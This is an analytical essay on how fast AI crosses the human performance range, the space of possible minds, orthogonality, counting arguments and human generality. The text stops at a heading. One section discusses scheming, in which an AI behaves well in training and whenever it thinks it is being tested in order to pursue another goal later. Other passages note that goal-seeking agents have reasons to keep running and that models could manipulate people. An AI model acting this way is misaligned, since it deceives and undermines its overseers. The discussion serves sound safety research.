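In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), AI Impacts estimates that programs took about 49 years to go from beginner to superhuman level. The period starts in 1957, when one program may have played at a rating of about 800, though the source for that rating is poor. It ends in 2006, when Rybka reached 2902 and the highest human rating was 2851. AI Impacts doesn't use Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Kasparov as the endpoint, because winning one match doesn't establish a higher rating.

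AI Impacts has made similar estimates for other tasks:

| Task | Start | End | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner | Superhuman | About 49 years |
| Go | Beginner | Superhuman | Over 30 years |
| English draughts | Beginner | Superhuman | Over 30 years |
| StarCraft (a strategy video game) | Beginner | High professional | About 20 years |
| ImageNet (labelling photographs) | Untrained person | Trained person | 3 years |

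Most of these tasks are games, so they may not be typical. The image-labelling figure also covers a much narrower range of ability than the others, because it excludes everyone worse than an ordinary untrained person.

These times don't directly measure how wide the human range is. The time to cross it equals its width divided by the speed of progress, which depends on how much money, computing power and talent people put in. Chess researchers in 1957 had very little money or computing power. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* attributes 30–50% of about a decade's progress in computer chess to more computing power and the rest to better algorithms.

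In Go, the human range of ability can look wide or narrow depending on whether it is measured by years of research or by one program's training time. Go programs as a whole took over 30 years to cross it, but AlphaGo Zero went from random moves to beating AlphaGo Lee after three days of training. The range was equally wide in both cases. Most of the 30 years went into finding the methods and waiting for the hardware.

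Chess programs also seem to have kept improving at a similar rate after they passed the best humans. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* takes its ratings from the Swedish Chess Computer Association, whose top program was rated 1631 in 1984. AI Impacts uses the same association's figures of 2902 for 2006 and 3558 for 2020. Programs therefore gained about 58 points a year until they reached the level of the best human, and about 47 a year afterwards.

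### Has crossing become faster?

AI systems have recently progressed to human expert level much faster than before. In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) surveyed tasks on which AI had passed human experts since 2023, and concluded that systems repeatedly went from well below expert level to expert level or above in about one to two years.

One of their best examples is GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. In late 2023, experts with PhDs scored 65% and the best model scored 39%. Within roughly a year, the leading models passed the experts. At the International Mathematical Olympiad, Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 points out of 42 in 2024, after people translated the problems into a formal language and the computers ran for days. In 2025, a DeepMind system scored 35, working in ordinary language within the contestants' time limit.

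Margondai and colleagues put less weight on a Microsoft study of medical diagnosis. Microsoft's AI system solved at least 80% of 304 difficult published cases, while 21 physicians averaged 20%. But the physicians were generalists who could not look anything up or consult colleagues, and the company was testing its own product.

The survey probably underestimates how long machines usually take to cross the human range, because it can only include crossings that have finished. Its examples also start well above the bottom of that range. GPQA questions have four answer choices, so a person who knew no science would score about 25%, which is lower than the model that scored 39%. Going from a silver medal to a gold at the Olympiad covers only a small part of the human range, near the top.

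However, some of the remaining human advantages in the survey have already shrunk. One was on ARC-AGI-2, a set of unfamiliar reasoning puzzles on which people succeeded in 62% of attempts and leading models scored under 5% in 2025. In November 2026, ARC Prize, which runs the test, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%. By then, models had also improved rapidly on the test's successor, ARC-AGI-3.

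### People on the same scale as models

Comparing the width of the human range with the speed of AI progress requires measuring both on one scale. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* attempts this by building on the research group Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which uses scores on many tests to estimate how capable each model is and how hard each test is. The lab collected human scores on the same tests and entered groups of people as if they were models.

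| Group | Position on the scale | When leading models reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | December 2022 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | February 2024 |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | May 2025 |
| Top performer | 4.53 | October 2027 (forecast) |

On this scale, experts score 1.99 units above average people, and top performers score 1.99 units above experts. Models went from average to expert level in 29 months. The lab forecasts that they will take another 29 months to reach the top level, based on a straight line through the leading models' scores. The full climb from average to top would therefore take just under five years. That is slow enough to notice but about ten times faster than in chess, although the chess figure starts with beginners.

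The human positions in the table are much less certain than they look. Most groups have only two to four scores, and the top performers have two. One of these came from a three-time Olympiad gold medallist taking a test of competition mathematics. The strongest model in the data was GPT-5, so the forecast also leaves out models released in 2026.

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab also removed 8 of the 38 tests because they were designed to be easy for people and hard for machines. With those tests included, average people ranked above the experts, because they had mostly taken the tests that are hard for machines, while the experts had mostly taken difficult science tests. A single scale works badly when different things are difficult for people and machines, and the apparent width of the human range then depends on which tests the researchers keep.

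### Research judgement

Many tests with human scores have fixed answers. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests something closer to expert work, which is deciding what experiments to run in AI research and what to conclude from them. Its eight new research tasks include choosing training data for a language model. In each attempt, the model or person described experiments in words and the same coding agent carried them out, which kept programming skill out of the comparison. Each model or person had 40 hours of computing on one H100, a chip widely used for AI, and up to 120 hours overall.

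Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and used the best human attempt on each task as the baseline. They then tested 20 models and measured how much compute each needed to match a given score. If the expert took 40 hours and a model reached the same score in 20, the model would have a compute multiplier of 2.

The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.30, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Between 2023 and December 2025, the multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14 months, and since then it has doubled about every three months. Going from half as efficient as the expert baseline to twice as efficient would take 28 months at the old rate and about six at the new one.

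The acceleration disappears when Jaffe and Sherburn compare final scores after the full 40 hours, ignoring how quickly each model got there. These scores doubled every 14.6 months, with no significant change in speed. Opus 5.5 finished only 14% above the expert baseline. From GPT-4 to Opus 5.5, models improved about 85-fold in computing efficiency but only about fivefold in final score.

TasteVal also gives only a rough idea of the human range. The experts' results varied widely, but each task had only a few experts and no beginners, and beating the best of them is easier than beating the best people in the world. The tasks had quick, clear scores, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be chance, and the experts never had to work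 without the scores.

TasteVal also did not cover choosing which problem to work on. Anthropic tested something closer to that with TASTE, a benchmark that involves picking the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Models did worse than human researchers, but a reader questioned the comparison in the discussion of *TASTE: Can AI Models Judge AI Safety Research Proposals?* because the researchers had talked over their judgements with one another and the models had not. Before the researchers did so, they agreed with each other no more than chance would predict.

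The best method a whole field has found is also much harder for machines to beat than one expert with 40 hours of computing. *When AI Designs AI* (2026) compares methods designed by AI agents with the best methods people had developed for six machine-learning tasks. Only 10 of 72 combinations of agent, task and reference material matched or beat the human method, and eight of those were on a single task, recognising emotions in text.

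## How large is the space of possible minds, and what does its size show?

Two minds at the same point in the human range can work very differently. To compare minds in more than one respect, researchers picture a space in which every point is a possible mind and similar minds lie close together. Some writers argue that because this space is so large, a machine more capable than people will probably also be alien to them.

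### A map instead of a dividing line

The idea of a space of possible minds goes back to "The structure of the space of possible minds", a 1984 paper by the computer scientist Aaron Sloman, which the science writer Philip Ball (2022) quotes at length in *The Book of Minds*. Sloman wanted researchers to stop looking for one boundary between things with minds and things without. He argued that the space is "not a continuum, nor is it a dichotomy", because it has many separate breaks. For example, no improvement to a thermostat's thermometer would let it learn to turn on the heating before the house got cold, but adding a memory of past temperatures could.

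Sloman proposed to survey what different minds can and can't do, including things they do internally, such as recognising a face, and then to work out which mechanisms give each mind its abilities. He later added in *An Alternative to Working on Machine Consciousness* that researchers need to understand the "niches" that minds occupy, the sets of requirements that different sorts of minds meet.

Ball reports that Sloman wanted AI researchers to worry less about how close machines could get to human cognition, and to learn more about how cognition evolved and how it works in squirrels, weaver birds and spiders. This aim is different from both copying the human mind and surpassing it. Researchers who followed this advice would have many more designs to borrow from than the human one, though Ball says the mapping of possible minds has scarcely begun.

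In *The Space of Possible Minds* (2018), Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics, describes a space that includes every mind on Earth, any extraterrestrial minds, minds that could have evolved but never did, and every AI that people might build. He doubts that a machine needs consciousness to reach human-level intelligence, and thinks we might build one that is aware of its surroundings but can't suffer.

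Shanahan (2025), in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, draws a map with two axes, human-likeness and capacity for consciousness. A brick sits in the corner where both are low. Shanahan leaves the corner for beings that are highly conscious but not at all human-like empty, and calls it the "void of inscrutability". He argues that we learned to use the word "conscious" by living alongside other people in a shared world, so the word would have no use for something whose complex behavior we could never make sense of. He would put such a thing near the brick. He rejects the objection, which many people will raise, that it either feels something or doesn't, whether or not we can find out. But he admits that the diagram is philosophically problematic and that its purpose is "purely rhetorical".

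Human-likeness on this map includes language, having a body and sharing an evolutionary history, as well as thinking by comparable processes, so language models are hard to place. Shanahan (2024), in *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica*, describes them as very human-like on the surface and "radically exotic" underneath. A user can rewind a conversation and get a different continuation, perhaps from what seems to be a different character. An operator could also pause a model for a year between two words without changing its answer, whereas a cook has to react when a pan boils over. Shanahan's 2025 paper deals only with chatbots like those of early 2024, without tools or memory of earlier conversations. Even so, it shows that a machine's distance from people on a map depends on which features the mapmaker counts.

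### Minds as programs

Yampolskiy (2014) argues in *The Universe of Minds* that if software can accurately simulate any mind, then every mind corresponds to a program. A program is a string of ones and zeros, which can be read as a whole number, so the possible minds can be represented as a subset of the whole numbers.

To prove that the set of possible minds is infinite, Roman Yampolskiy imagines a mind whose favourite number is N. Copying it and changing the favourite number to N + 1 produces a new mind, and this process can continue forever. A second proof produces new minds by adding a delay of one nanosecond after each step of a program, then two nanoseconds, and so on. About 100 billion people have ever lived, so human minds are a tiny part of this infinite set.

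The proofs show that there are infinitely many minds we could tell apart, but not how many of them differ in ways that matter to us. For example, two copies of a person who differ only in whether they prefer the number 7 or 8 count as different minds, but they are hardly alien to each other.

Nobody can say what "most" programs in an infinite set are like without first setting a maximum length or giving some programs more weight than others. The programs can't all have the same chance of being picked, because the chances have to add up to 1. They would add up to zero if each chance were zero, and to more than 1 if each were even slightly above zero.

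One natural choice is to favour simple programs. Yampolskiy suggests measuring the complexity of a mind's design by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that would produce it. The number 10¹³ has 14 digits but a short description, whereas 10,000 random digits have no description much shorter than themselves. No general method can calculate Kolmogorov complexity.

Yampolskiy also argues that some minds have too many possible states for any human mind to understand them fully. This limit is weaker than it sounds, because we can often predict what matters about a machine without understanding all of it. For example, people can predict that a chess engine will beat them, even though few can predict its next move.

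### What follows from the number of minds?

Yudkowsky drew a map of the space of possible minds. Yampolskiy quotes him as saying that all humans fit into "a tiny little circle" on it, inside a larger but still tiny circle for all biological life. The rest of the map is for other possible minds.

Yudkowsky considers minds that can be specified in a trillion bits or less, of which there are roughly 2 to the power of a trillion. Gyges's *Counting Arguments and AI* quotes Yudkowsky's conclusion that any claim about all of them has "two to the trillionth power chances to be falsified". A claim that at least one mind has some property has as many chances to be true. Yudkowsky therefore thinks we should distrust anyone who tells us what every AI, or no AI, will do.

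This is a good warning, because one counterexample is enough to refute a claim about all minds. But a claim isn't false just because it covers many cases, and we can trust a claim about all minds if we know why it has to hold. There are infinitely many even numbers above 2, and none of them is prime, because all of them are divisible by 2. Minds that are programs also share some limits. Turing proved that no program can work out, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, and this limit applies to every program in Yudkowsky's space.

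### Can any goal go with any level of intelligence?

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) also treats human minds as a tight cluster, because people's brains are so alike. But the paper is mainly about what minds want. Its orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. By intelligence, Bostrom means roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. A machine could use this skill to cure diseases, make paperclips or count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

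It is tempting to object that a truly intelligent machine would see that counting sand is pointless. Bostrom has several answers:

- David Hume thought that beliefs alone can't move anyone to act without a desire. If so, a machine could believe that counting sand was pointless and carry on.
- Even if beliefs can motivate, a strong enough desire might override them.
- A machine might plan superbly and still lack whatever ability people use to grasp moral facts.

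The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain unless it falls on a Tuesday. He would accept great suffering next Tuesday to avoid slight pain on another day. Parfit thought this preference irrational, but the man could still be excellent at planning around it, which is all that Bostrom's thesis requires. The disagreement is therefore partly about what "intelligence" means. If we defined it to include wisdom, the thesis would be false, but a machine that planned well without being wise would be just as dangerous.

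Bostrom allows for some exceptions to the thesis. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. More importantly, he says in a footnote that the thesis is about what is logically possible and does not imply that it would be easy to give a superintelligence a particular goal. The thesis also does not establish how likely any combination of intelligence and goal is.

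In *Arguing orthogonality, published form*, Stuart Armstrong defends the narrower thesis that if people can build human-level AI at all, they can build it with an extremely broad range of goals, and that the same holds for superintelligence. This is closer to engineering, but it is still a thesis about what people could build.

Bostrom thinks a superintelligence could still be predictable in some ways. If its designers are competent, we can expect it to pursue the goal they chose. If they copied it from a human brain, it might inherit that person's motives, unless the copying or later improvements corrupted them. We can also ask what would help with nearly any goal, which lets us make predictions about a huge variety of minds. For example, an agent that wants to achieve something in the future usually has a reason to keep running until then, whether it wants to cure diseases or count sand.

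He also wrote that it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal, such as counting sand, than one with human-like values. This seemed more obvious in 2012 than it does now. Training on human text has since produced systems whose statements about fairness and kindness resemble people's, and developers would have to do extra work to give one of them the sole goal of counting sand. It is less clear how well such statements reflect a system's goals.

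### A toy space of 1,024 programs

Yudkowsky also makes a claim about the machines people will actually build. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Gyges quotes, he and Nate Soares say that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely" to match ours however people train it. The number of possible alien minds could support this claim only with a further assumption about how likely training is to produce each one.

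A small example shows how much depends on this assumption. Each program is ten bits long, and each bit decides whether the program helps people in one situation. The program's power rises from none in situation 1 to a great deal in situation 10. A program counts as friendly here if it helps in at least nine situations. Of the 1,024 possible programs, only 11 are friendly: one that always helps and ten that fail once. If we count every program equally, about 99% are unfriendly.

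Now give simpler programs more weight. A standard rule gives a program with a description n bits long a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so every extra bit halves the weight. "Always help" and "never help" are the simplest programs here. Each time a program switches between helping and not helping, its description must also say where. There are nine possible places, so this takes about three bits and divides the weight by eight. The total weights are then:

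All programs: 2 × (1 + 1/8)⁹ ≈ 5.77

Friendly programs: 1 + 2 × (1/8) + 8 × (1/64) ≈ 1.38

In the second line, the 1 is for the program that always helps. The next term is for the two programs that fail only in the first or only in the last situation, and so switch once. The last term is for the eight that fail in just one of the situations in between, and so switch twice. Friendly programs now have 24% of the weight instead of 1%. Programs that help at most once also have 24%, because "never help" is just as simple as "always help".

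Training changes the weights again. Suppose developers can train in only five of the situations and keep only the programs that help in all five.

| Programs that remain | Friendly share, counted equally | Friendly share, weighted by simplicity |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,024 | 1% | 24% |
| The 32 that help in situations 1 to 5 | 19% | 66% |
| The 32 that help in situations 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 | 19% | 99% |

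The developers' choice of training situations matters a great deal when programs are weighted by simplicity. If they train only in situations where the program has little power, one surviving program helps in the first five situations and in none of the others. Weighting by simplicity more than doubles this program's share, from 3% to 7%, because "help until you have power" is also a simple rule. Training across the whole range of situations eliminates this program.

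The percentages depend on my choice of situations and weights, and nobody knows how to calculate such weights for a large neural network. But developers do face the problem in the second row. They can't safely give an untested AI a lot of real power to see what it does, so they have to train and test it in simulations or in situations where it has less power.

### The dispute about counting arguments

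Gyges calls the step from "most possible minds are hostile" to "ours will be hostile" a counting argument, and compares it to a creationist argument about proteins. Creationists argue that because very few possible proteins do anything useful, a useful one could never have arisen by chance. But evolution modifies existing proteins rather than picking new ones at random. The proteins for seeing red and green are about 96% similar, so one could easily have evolved from the other.

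AI developers also start from what they already have, mostly human data and earlier AI systems. Gyges says the closest thing to drawing a mind at random is setting up a neural network without training it, and such a network produces only noise.

This seems right for systems that learn mainly from human text. But Gyges concedes that some training, such as on pure mathematics, has little to do with human values. AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without human games, became skilled without picking up a human style of play, let alone human values. So the more developers train on outcomes rather than human examples, the less reassurance we can take from the human data.

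Gyges also thinks that counting possible minds is the core of Yudkowsky's case for doom. Another critique, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, presents Yudkowsky and Soares as relying on an analogy with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who had children, but people invented contraception, so training might likewise produce an AI with goals other than those its developers rewarded. The analogy may be poor, but it concerns what a selection process does, so it doesn't depend on counting minds.

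*Counting arguments in AI safety*, an online essay, uses a nineteenth-century puzzle to question the idea of a random mind. An equilateral triangle sits inside a circle, with its corners on the circle. The puzzle is to find the probability that a random straight line from one point on the circle to another is longer than a side of the triangle.

- If we pick the two end points at random, the answer is 1/3.
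- If we pick a random point along a radius and draw the line at right angles to it, the answer is 1/2.
- If we pick the middle of the line at random from the area inside the circle, the answer is 1/4.

All three methods treat the possibilities equally, but each counts different possibilities. The essay compares this to a map on which Greenland looks almost as large as Africa. Counting possible goals and counting settings of a neural network may likewise give very different proportions of friendly AIs.

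A commenter replied that the counting method hardly matters, because on almost any reasonable one, friendly goals make up a tiny share of possible goals unless we add specific information that favours them. The commenter asked whether the essay's author would give even odds to a superintelligence spending its time building anime cat-girls. Nobody should, so ignorance about a goal doesn't justify giving it even odds, and a goal that needs a long description should start out less likely than a simple one.

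The author answered with an example from biology. Of all the creatures at least as intelligent as a mouse that DNA could produce, perhaps only a tiny share would have legs, and most would be blobs of brain. Yet legs are common among the intelligent animals that exist, because evolution selected for them. The author still accepted that counting possibilities gives some evidence when we know nothing else, but gave it less weight the less it reflects how developers train AI.

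The biological example shows that a rare property can become common under the right selection, but it can't establish that AI training is the right selection for friendliness. Evolution rewarded legs directly because they help animals survive, whereas developers can only reward behaviour that looks friendly to whoever is scoring it.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope attack a more specific argument about scheming, in which an AI behaves well during training in order to pursue another goal later. The argument is that almost any goal could give an AI a reason to scheme, so there seem to be many more possible schemers than honest models, and training therefore seems more likely to produce a schemer.

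Belrose and Pope point out that similar reasoning would lead us to expect neural networks to memorise their training examples and fail on everything else. One network learned to add pairs of numbers between 0 and 9,999 using only 992 of the 100 million possible pairs. Countless other rules fit those examples and give wrong answers elsewhere, but the network learned one that worked on new problems. Training evidently favours some rules over others, so we can't predict its results by counting the rules that fit.

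This is a strong objection to counting alone, though memorising is easier to detect than scheming. Developers can detect memorising by testing a network on problems they kept out of its training. A schemer would pass many such tests, since it would have a reason to behave well whenever it thought someone was testing it.

Critics also complained that Belrose and Pope had refuted only one argument for scheming, and that they exaggerated by saying that counting provides "no evidence". Belrose replied that they had also discussed an argument about simplicity, and that "no evidence" is a fair way to describe a negligible amount. Either way, refuting an argument for scheming doesn't show that scheming is unlikely. To judge how likely it is, we need evidence about training itself.

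### Do different networks come to resemble one another?

Some of that evidence comes from comparing existing trained networks. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung and colleagues argued that as networks become more capable, their internal representations become more alike. A representation is the long list of numbers that a network produces for an input, and inputs that the network treats as similar get similar lists.

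Huh and colleagues gave pictures to vision models and the captions of those pictures to language models, then checked whether the two kinds of model placed the same items close together. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely its groupings matched those of strong vision models. The researchers suggest this happens because the same world produces both pictures and captions, so a model that learns enough about either will learn about that world.

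The agreement still reached only 0.16 out of a maximum of 1, and Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap was noise or a real difference.

Later tests have given mixed support. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), Rishi Jha and colleagues translated representations of text from one model to another without any text that both models had processed. This could hardly work if the models had arranged their texts in unrelated ways. But *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), by Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić, found that common measures of similarity give larger networks higher scores partly by chance. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in the overall arrangement disappeared, but the agreement about which items are close neighbours remained.

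These results are evidence against the idea that each new network is an independent draw from a vast space of alien minds. They are weaker evidence about capable minds in general, because developers build these networks with similar designs and data. A mind built very differently might not converge with them.

Two systems could represent the world identically and still have different goals. Two chess players can understand a position in the same way while one wants White to win and the other wants Black to. If a programmer reversed the sign of AlphaGo Zero's forecast of the winner, its search would use the same knowledge of Go to look for losing moves. Similarly, a language model may need an accurate representation of what people value to predict what they will write. Developers could build on this knowledge to train the model to act on those values, but the model could also use it to manipulate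 people.

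## Is human intelligence general, and what could lie above it?

On Yudkowsky's map of possible minds, all of humanity fits into one tiny circle. Yet human intelligence seems general, since people learn medicine, plumbing and algebra. In late 2025, two of the best-known AI researchers argued in public about whether it is. If people can in principle learn anything, a machine that matched them would already have most of the breadth worth having, but if they are specialists, a machine that copied them would also have their gaps.

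### Specialists or generalists?

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence and that our sense of being general is "simply an illusion". The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports his main example, chess, which he says people play badly because they can't hold enough possible continuations in memory. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Elon Musk joined in to say "Demis is right", according to The Hans India's *Can AI Ever Match Humans?*

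Hassabis's argument relies on the Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can carry out any computation another computer can. He regards the brain as an approximate Turing machine, and therefore able to learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. A person with enough paper could, for example, work through a chess engine's program by hand and play as well as the engine. But at one step per second, a move that takes the engine a billion steps would take the person more than 30 years.

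LeCun and three co-authors make much the same objection in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They doubt that brains are approximate Turing machines, but say it hardly matters because people have finite time, memory and attention, and so can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. "We feel general because we can't perceive our blind spots," they write.

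They are right that the sliver is tiny. Twenty yes-or-no facts can be combined in about a million ways. A rule can answer yes or no to each combination, so the number of possible rules has more than 315,000 digits. Nearly all of these rules have no pattern, so the only way to learn one is to memorise a million answers, which people can't do. Machines soon fail too, because with 60 facts the list would have more than a billion billion answers. Nobody needs such rules, so we learn little about how well people handle the problems that matter by counting them.

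Chess and echolocation are better evidence of gaps in human ability, because machines play chess far better than we do and bats find their way by echoes. Goldfeder and colleagues also point to Moravec's paradox, the observation that chess is easy for computers and walking is hard, while the reverse is true for people. They think walking feels easy to us because our ancestors' survival depended on it. Whether Magnus Carlsen is good at chess depends on the comparison, since he is far better than a beginner and well below a leading program, but they deny that he is objectively good.

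The two sides also disagree about what should count as a human ability. LeCun judges the brain by what it can do unaided, and remarks in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) that a $30 gadget can beat you at chess. Hassabis is more impressed that people invented chess, science and the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. People can get around many of their limits by building machines such as chess computers and sonar, but those machines surpass people at the tasks they were built for.

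### The "no free lunch" theorem

LeCun thinks no machine could be completely general either. He and his co-authors cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. It implies that if we count every possible problem equally, no method of learning or search does better on average than any other.

Suppose a learner sees nine lit lights in a row and has to predict whether the tenth is on. Of the 1,024 patterns ten lights can form, two begin with nine lights on, and the tenth is on in one and off in the other. The learner will therefore be right half the time whether it predicts "on" or "off".

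The theorem's weakness is its assumption that every pattern is equally likely. If each switch between on and off makes a pattern eight times less likely, as in the toy space of programs, predicting "on" is right eight times out of nine. The real world has many regularities, and a method that exploits them can do well on a huge variety of real problems. Hassabis accepts that any finite system must specialise to some extent in the kinds of problem it learns from. This doesn't rule out a machine that is more general than people, or better than them at everything they do.

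Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that limited resources favor specialization. A fixed supply of energy spread over infinitely many tasks leaves almost none for each, so a system that concentrates on fewer tasks should do better at them. They doubt that an AI trained both to predict how proteins fold and to fold laundry would match a specialist such as AlphaFold on proteins. Learning one task can interfere with another when both compete for the same parameters, though it can also help when the tasks have something in common.

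They allow one large exception, for a system that contains specialists. Some language models already send each input to selected parts of the network. To its users, such a system could still be a single machine that does everything. It could also be worse at protein folding than the best specialized program, yet far better than any person.

### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues would replace AGI as a goal with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, a system that can adapt to exceed people at any task people can do, and to do useful tasks that people can't. It doesn't need to have all these skills at once, and is judged by how quickly it acquires new ones. They consider imitating people "far too limited a goal", since machines can exceed human performance through self-play or simulation.

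This definition departs from generality less than it seems to, because a system that could learn to beat people at anything they do would be general in roughly Hassabis's sense. The definition also depends on which non-human tasks are useful, but Goldfeder and colleagues don't define "utility".

To build such a system, they recommend self-supervised learning, in which a network learns by predicting hidden or later parts of its data, and world models, which predict the results of actions. They have less faith in models that write one token at a time, because errors accumulate. If each token had a 0.1% chance of containing a fatal mistake, only about one in 22,000 answers of 10,000 tokens would be free of fatal mistakes.

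That calculation assumes the model never notices and repairs a mistake, but programming agents can test their work and fix it. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, cites an AI-driven rewrite of a 500,000-line program in another programming language that took less than two weeks.

### A score over all computable tasks

Most measures of machine intelligence use people as the yardstick. In 2007, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who are both among Genewein's co-authors, proposed one that doesn't. Their measure is an agent's average performance over every task that a computer could simulate:

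Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E

- **π** is the agent, a rule for choosing the next action from everything it has seen and done so far.
- **μ** is an environment, which responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. The rewards define the task.
- **E** is the set of all computable environments.
- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1.
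- **K(μ)** is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of its shortest program.
- **Υ** (the Greek letter upsilon) is the agent's score.

As in the toy space, simpler environments get more weight, so one that takes 10 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20. This avoids the "no free lunch" result, because environments no longer count equally and an agent that looks for simple patterns has an advantage.

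The weighting also makes the score a strange guide to practical ability. If the shortest program for chess takes several hundred bits, improving from beginner to champion changes the score by less than one part in 2¹⁰⁰. Program length depends on the programming language, too. Someone could invent a language in which a single bit stands for chess, and then chess would dominate the score. Genewein and colleagues admit that the choice of language may matter in practice, and say they don't use the measure literally.

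The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter devised. It repeats three steps:

1. It considers every computable environment it might be in, giving simpler ones a higher probability at the start.
2. It updates these probabilities after each observation, so environments that predicted badly lose ground.
3. It compares possible plans by their expected reward across all the environments, and takes the first action of the best plan.

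Suppose AIXI has seen a light flash red three times. The rule "always red" might take 5 bits to write, and "red three times, then blue" might take 9. Both fit the flashes so far, but the shorter rule is 2⁴, or 16, times as probable, so AIXI would predict red. It would also try an unfamiliar button if what it learned seemed likely to bring more reward later. AIXI gets the best average result across environments but not the best result in each one, so a program designed for chess could beat it at chess while it was still learning the rules.

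Nobody can build AIXI or calculate the score exactly. The score requires the Kolmogorov complexity of infinitely many environments, which no program can work out in general. AIXI would also need a way to tell which candidate programs will run forever, and Turing proved that no method can do this for all programs.

Programmers can still approximate AIXI by limiting the length of the candidate programs and the number of steps each one runs. Raising these limits brings the approximation closer to AIXI. Genewein and colleagues conclude that intelligence forms a continuum with AIXI at the top, and nothing in this construction makes the human level an upper limit.

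The theory doesn't establish how far along the continuum a system can get in practice with limited computing power. Every extra bit of program length doubles the number of programs to try, so the crudest approximations need enormous increases in computing power for small gains. There may also be no room for improvement on a particular task, such as tic-tac-toe, which many people already play perfectly.

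### How limits shape human thinking

If machines can be more intelligent than people, it is a further question whether they would think in similar ways. The cognitive scientist Thomas Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, traces many features of human thinking to three limits:

- **Time.** People have to learn from the experience of one lifetime, so they need to draw good conclusions from few examples.
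- **Computation.** A person has one brain and can't add more nerve cells to it, so it pays to divide hard problems into parts and to think only as much as a problem deserves.
- **Communication.** Nobody can copy knowledge directly from one brain to another. People rely on language and teaching instead, which let each generation build on the last.

This explanation is at Marr's computational level because it starts from the problem human minds have to solve. A machine without these limits faces a different problem, so there is less reason for it to work the way a human mind does. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million practice games, which would take a person playing ten a day more than 1,300 years, so it had little need for the human ability to learn from a few games.

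Griffiths's argument is weaker for machines that learn from people. Human text is full of methods that suit short lives and small memories, such as worked examples and simplified explanations, and a language model may learn them without needing them. Machines also have limits. A household robot, for example, has to learn to wash up without breaking thousands of plates, so it can't rely on unlimited trial and error.

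### What digital minds gain and what they may lose

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital minds, all of which grow with better or more plentiful computers:

- **Faster input and output.** Today's language models can take in several books within seconds.
- **Faster thinking.** More computing power can speed up each step or let a system explore many lines of thought at once.
- **Larger memory.** A system can keep far more in mind at once, and current models have already memorised large parts of the internet.
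- **Freedom from particular hardware.** A system can move to a better computer, perhaps even while running.
- **Perfect copying.** Its owners can duplicate everything it has learned, restore it from a backup, or start and stop copies as needed.
- **Shared experience.** Identical copies can learn from different experiences and then pool the changes to their parameters.

These advantages bear on Griffiths's limits because a thousand copies could gather a thousand years of experience in a year and share the results. Sharing is imperfect, though, since a record of someone else's actions can mislead. If a doctor gives a drug only to the sickest patients, a machine that studies the records may conclude that the drug kills people.

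Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more and better chips, grows about tenfold a year. If that continued for a decade, developers could run ten billion copies of an AI system for each one they can run today, more than the number of people alive. More copies would not make any single one more intelligent. Whether a huge group could achieve what no member could alone would depend on how well the copies worked together.

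Fast communication may also have a drawback. Genewein and colleagues describe an argument by Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning researcher, that the human communication bottleneck makes us think better. People can process far more information than they can take in or express, so they have to form compact ideas of the world and of one another that let a few words convey a great deal. A machine that can exchange huge files may never need such ideas, and so may never learn to form them.

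Training on human text gives machines many of our abstractions, but it is unclear whether it teaches them to invent good new ones. However, designers can create a bottleneck on purpose. In *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun describes networks that discard details they can't predict and make predictions from what remains. He compares this to science. The gas law predicts a gas's pressure while ignoring the positions of its molecules, and the backward motion of some planets became easy to explain once astronomers put the Sun at the centre. If this works, a machine could learn abstractions without having to communicate as slowly as a person.

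### A high bar for superintelligence

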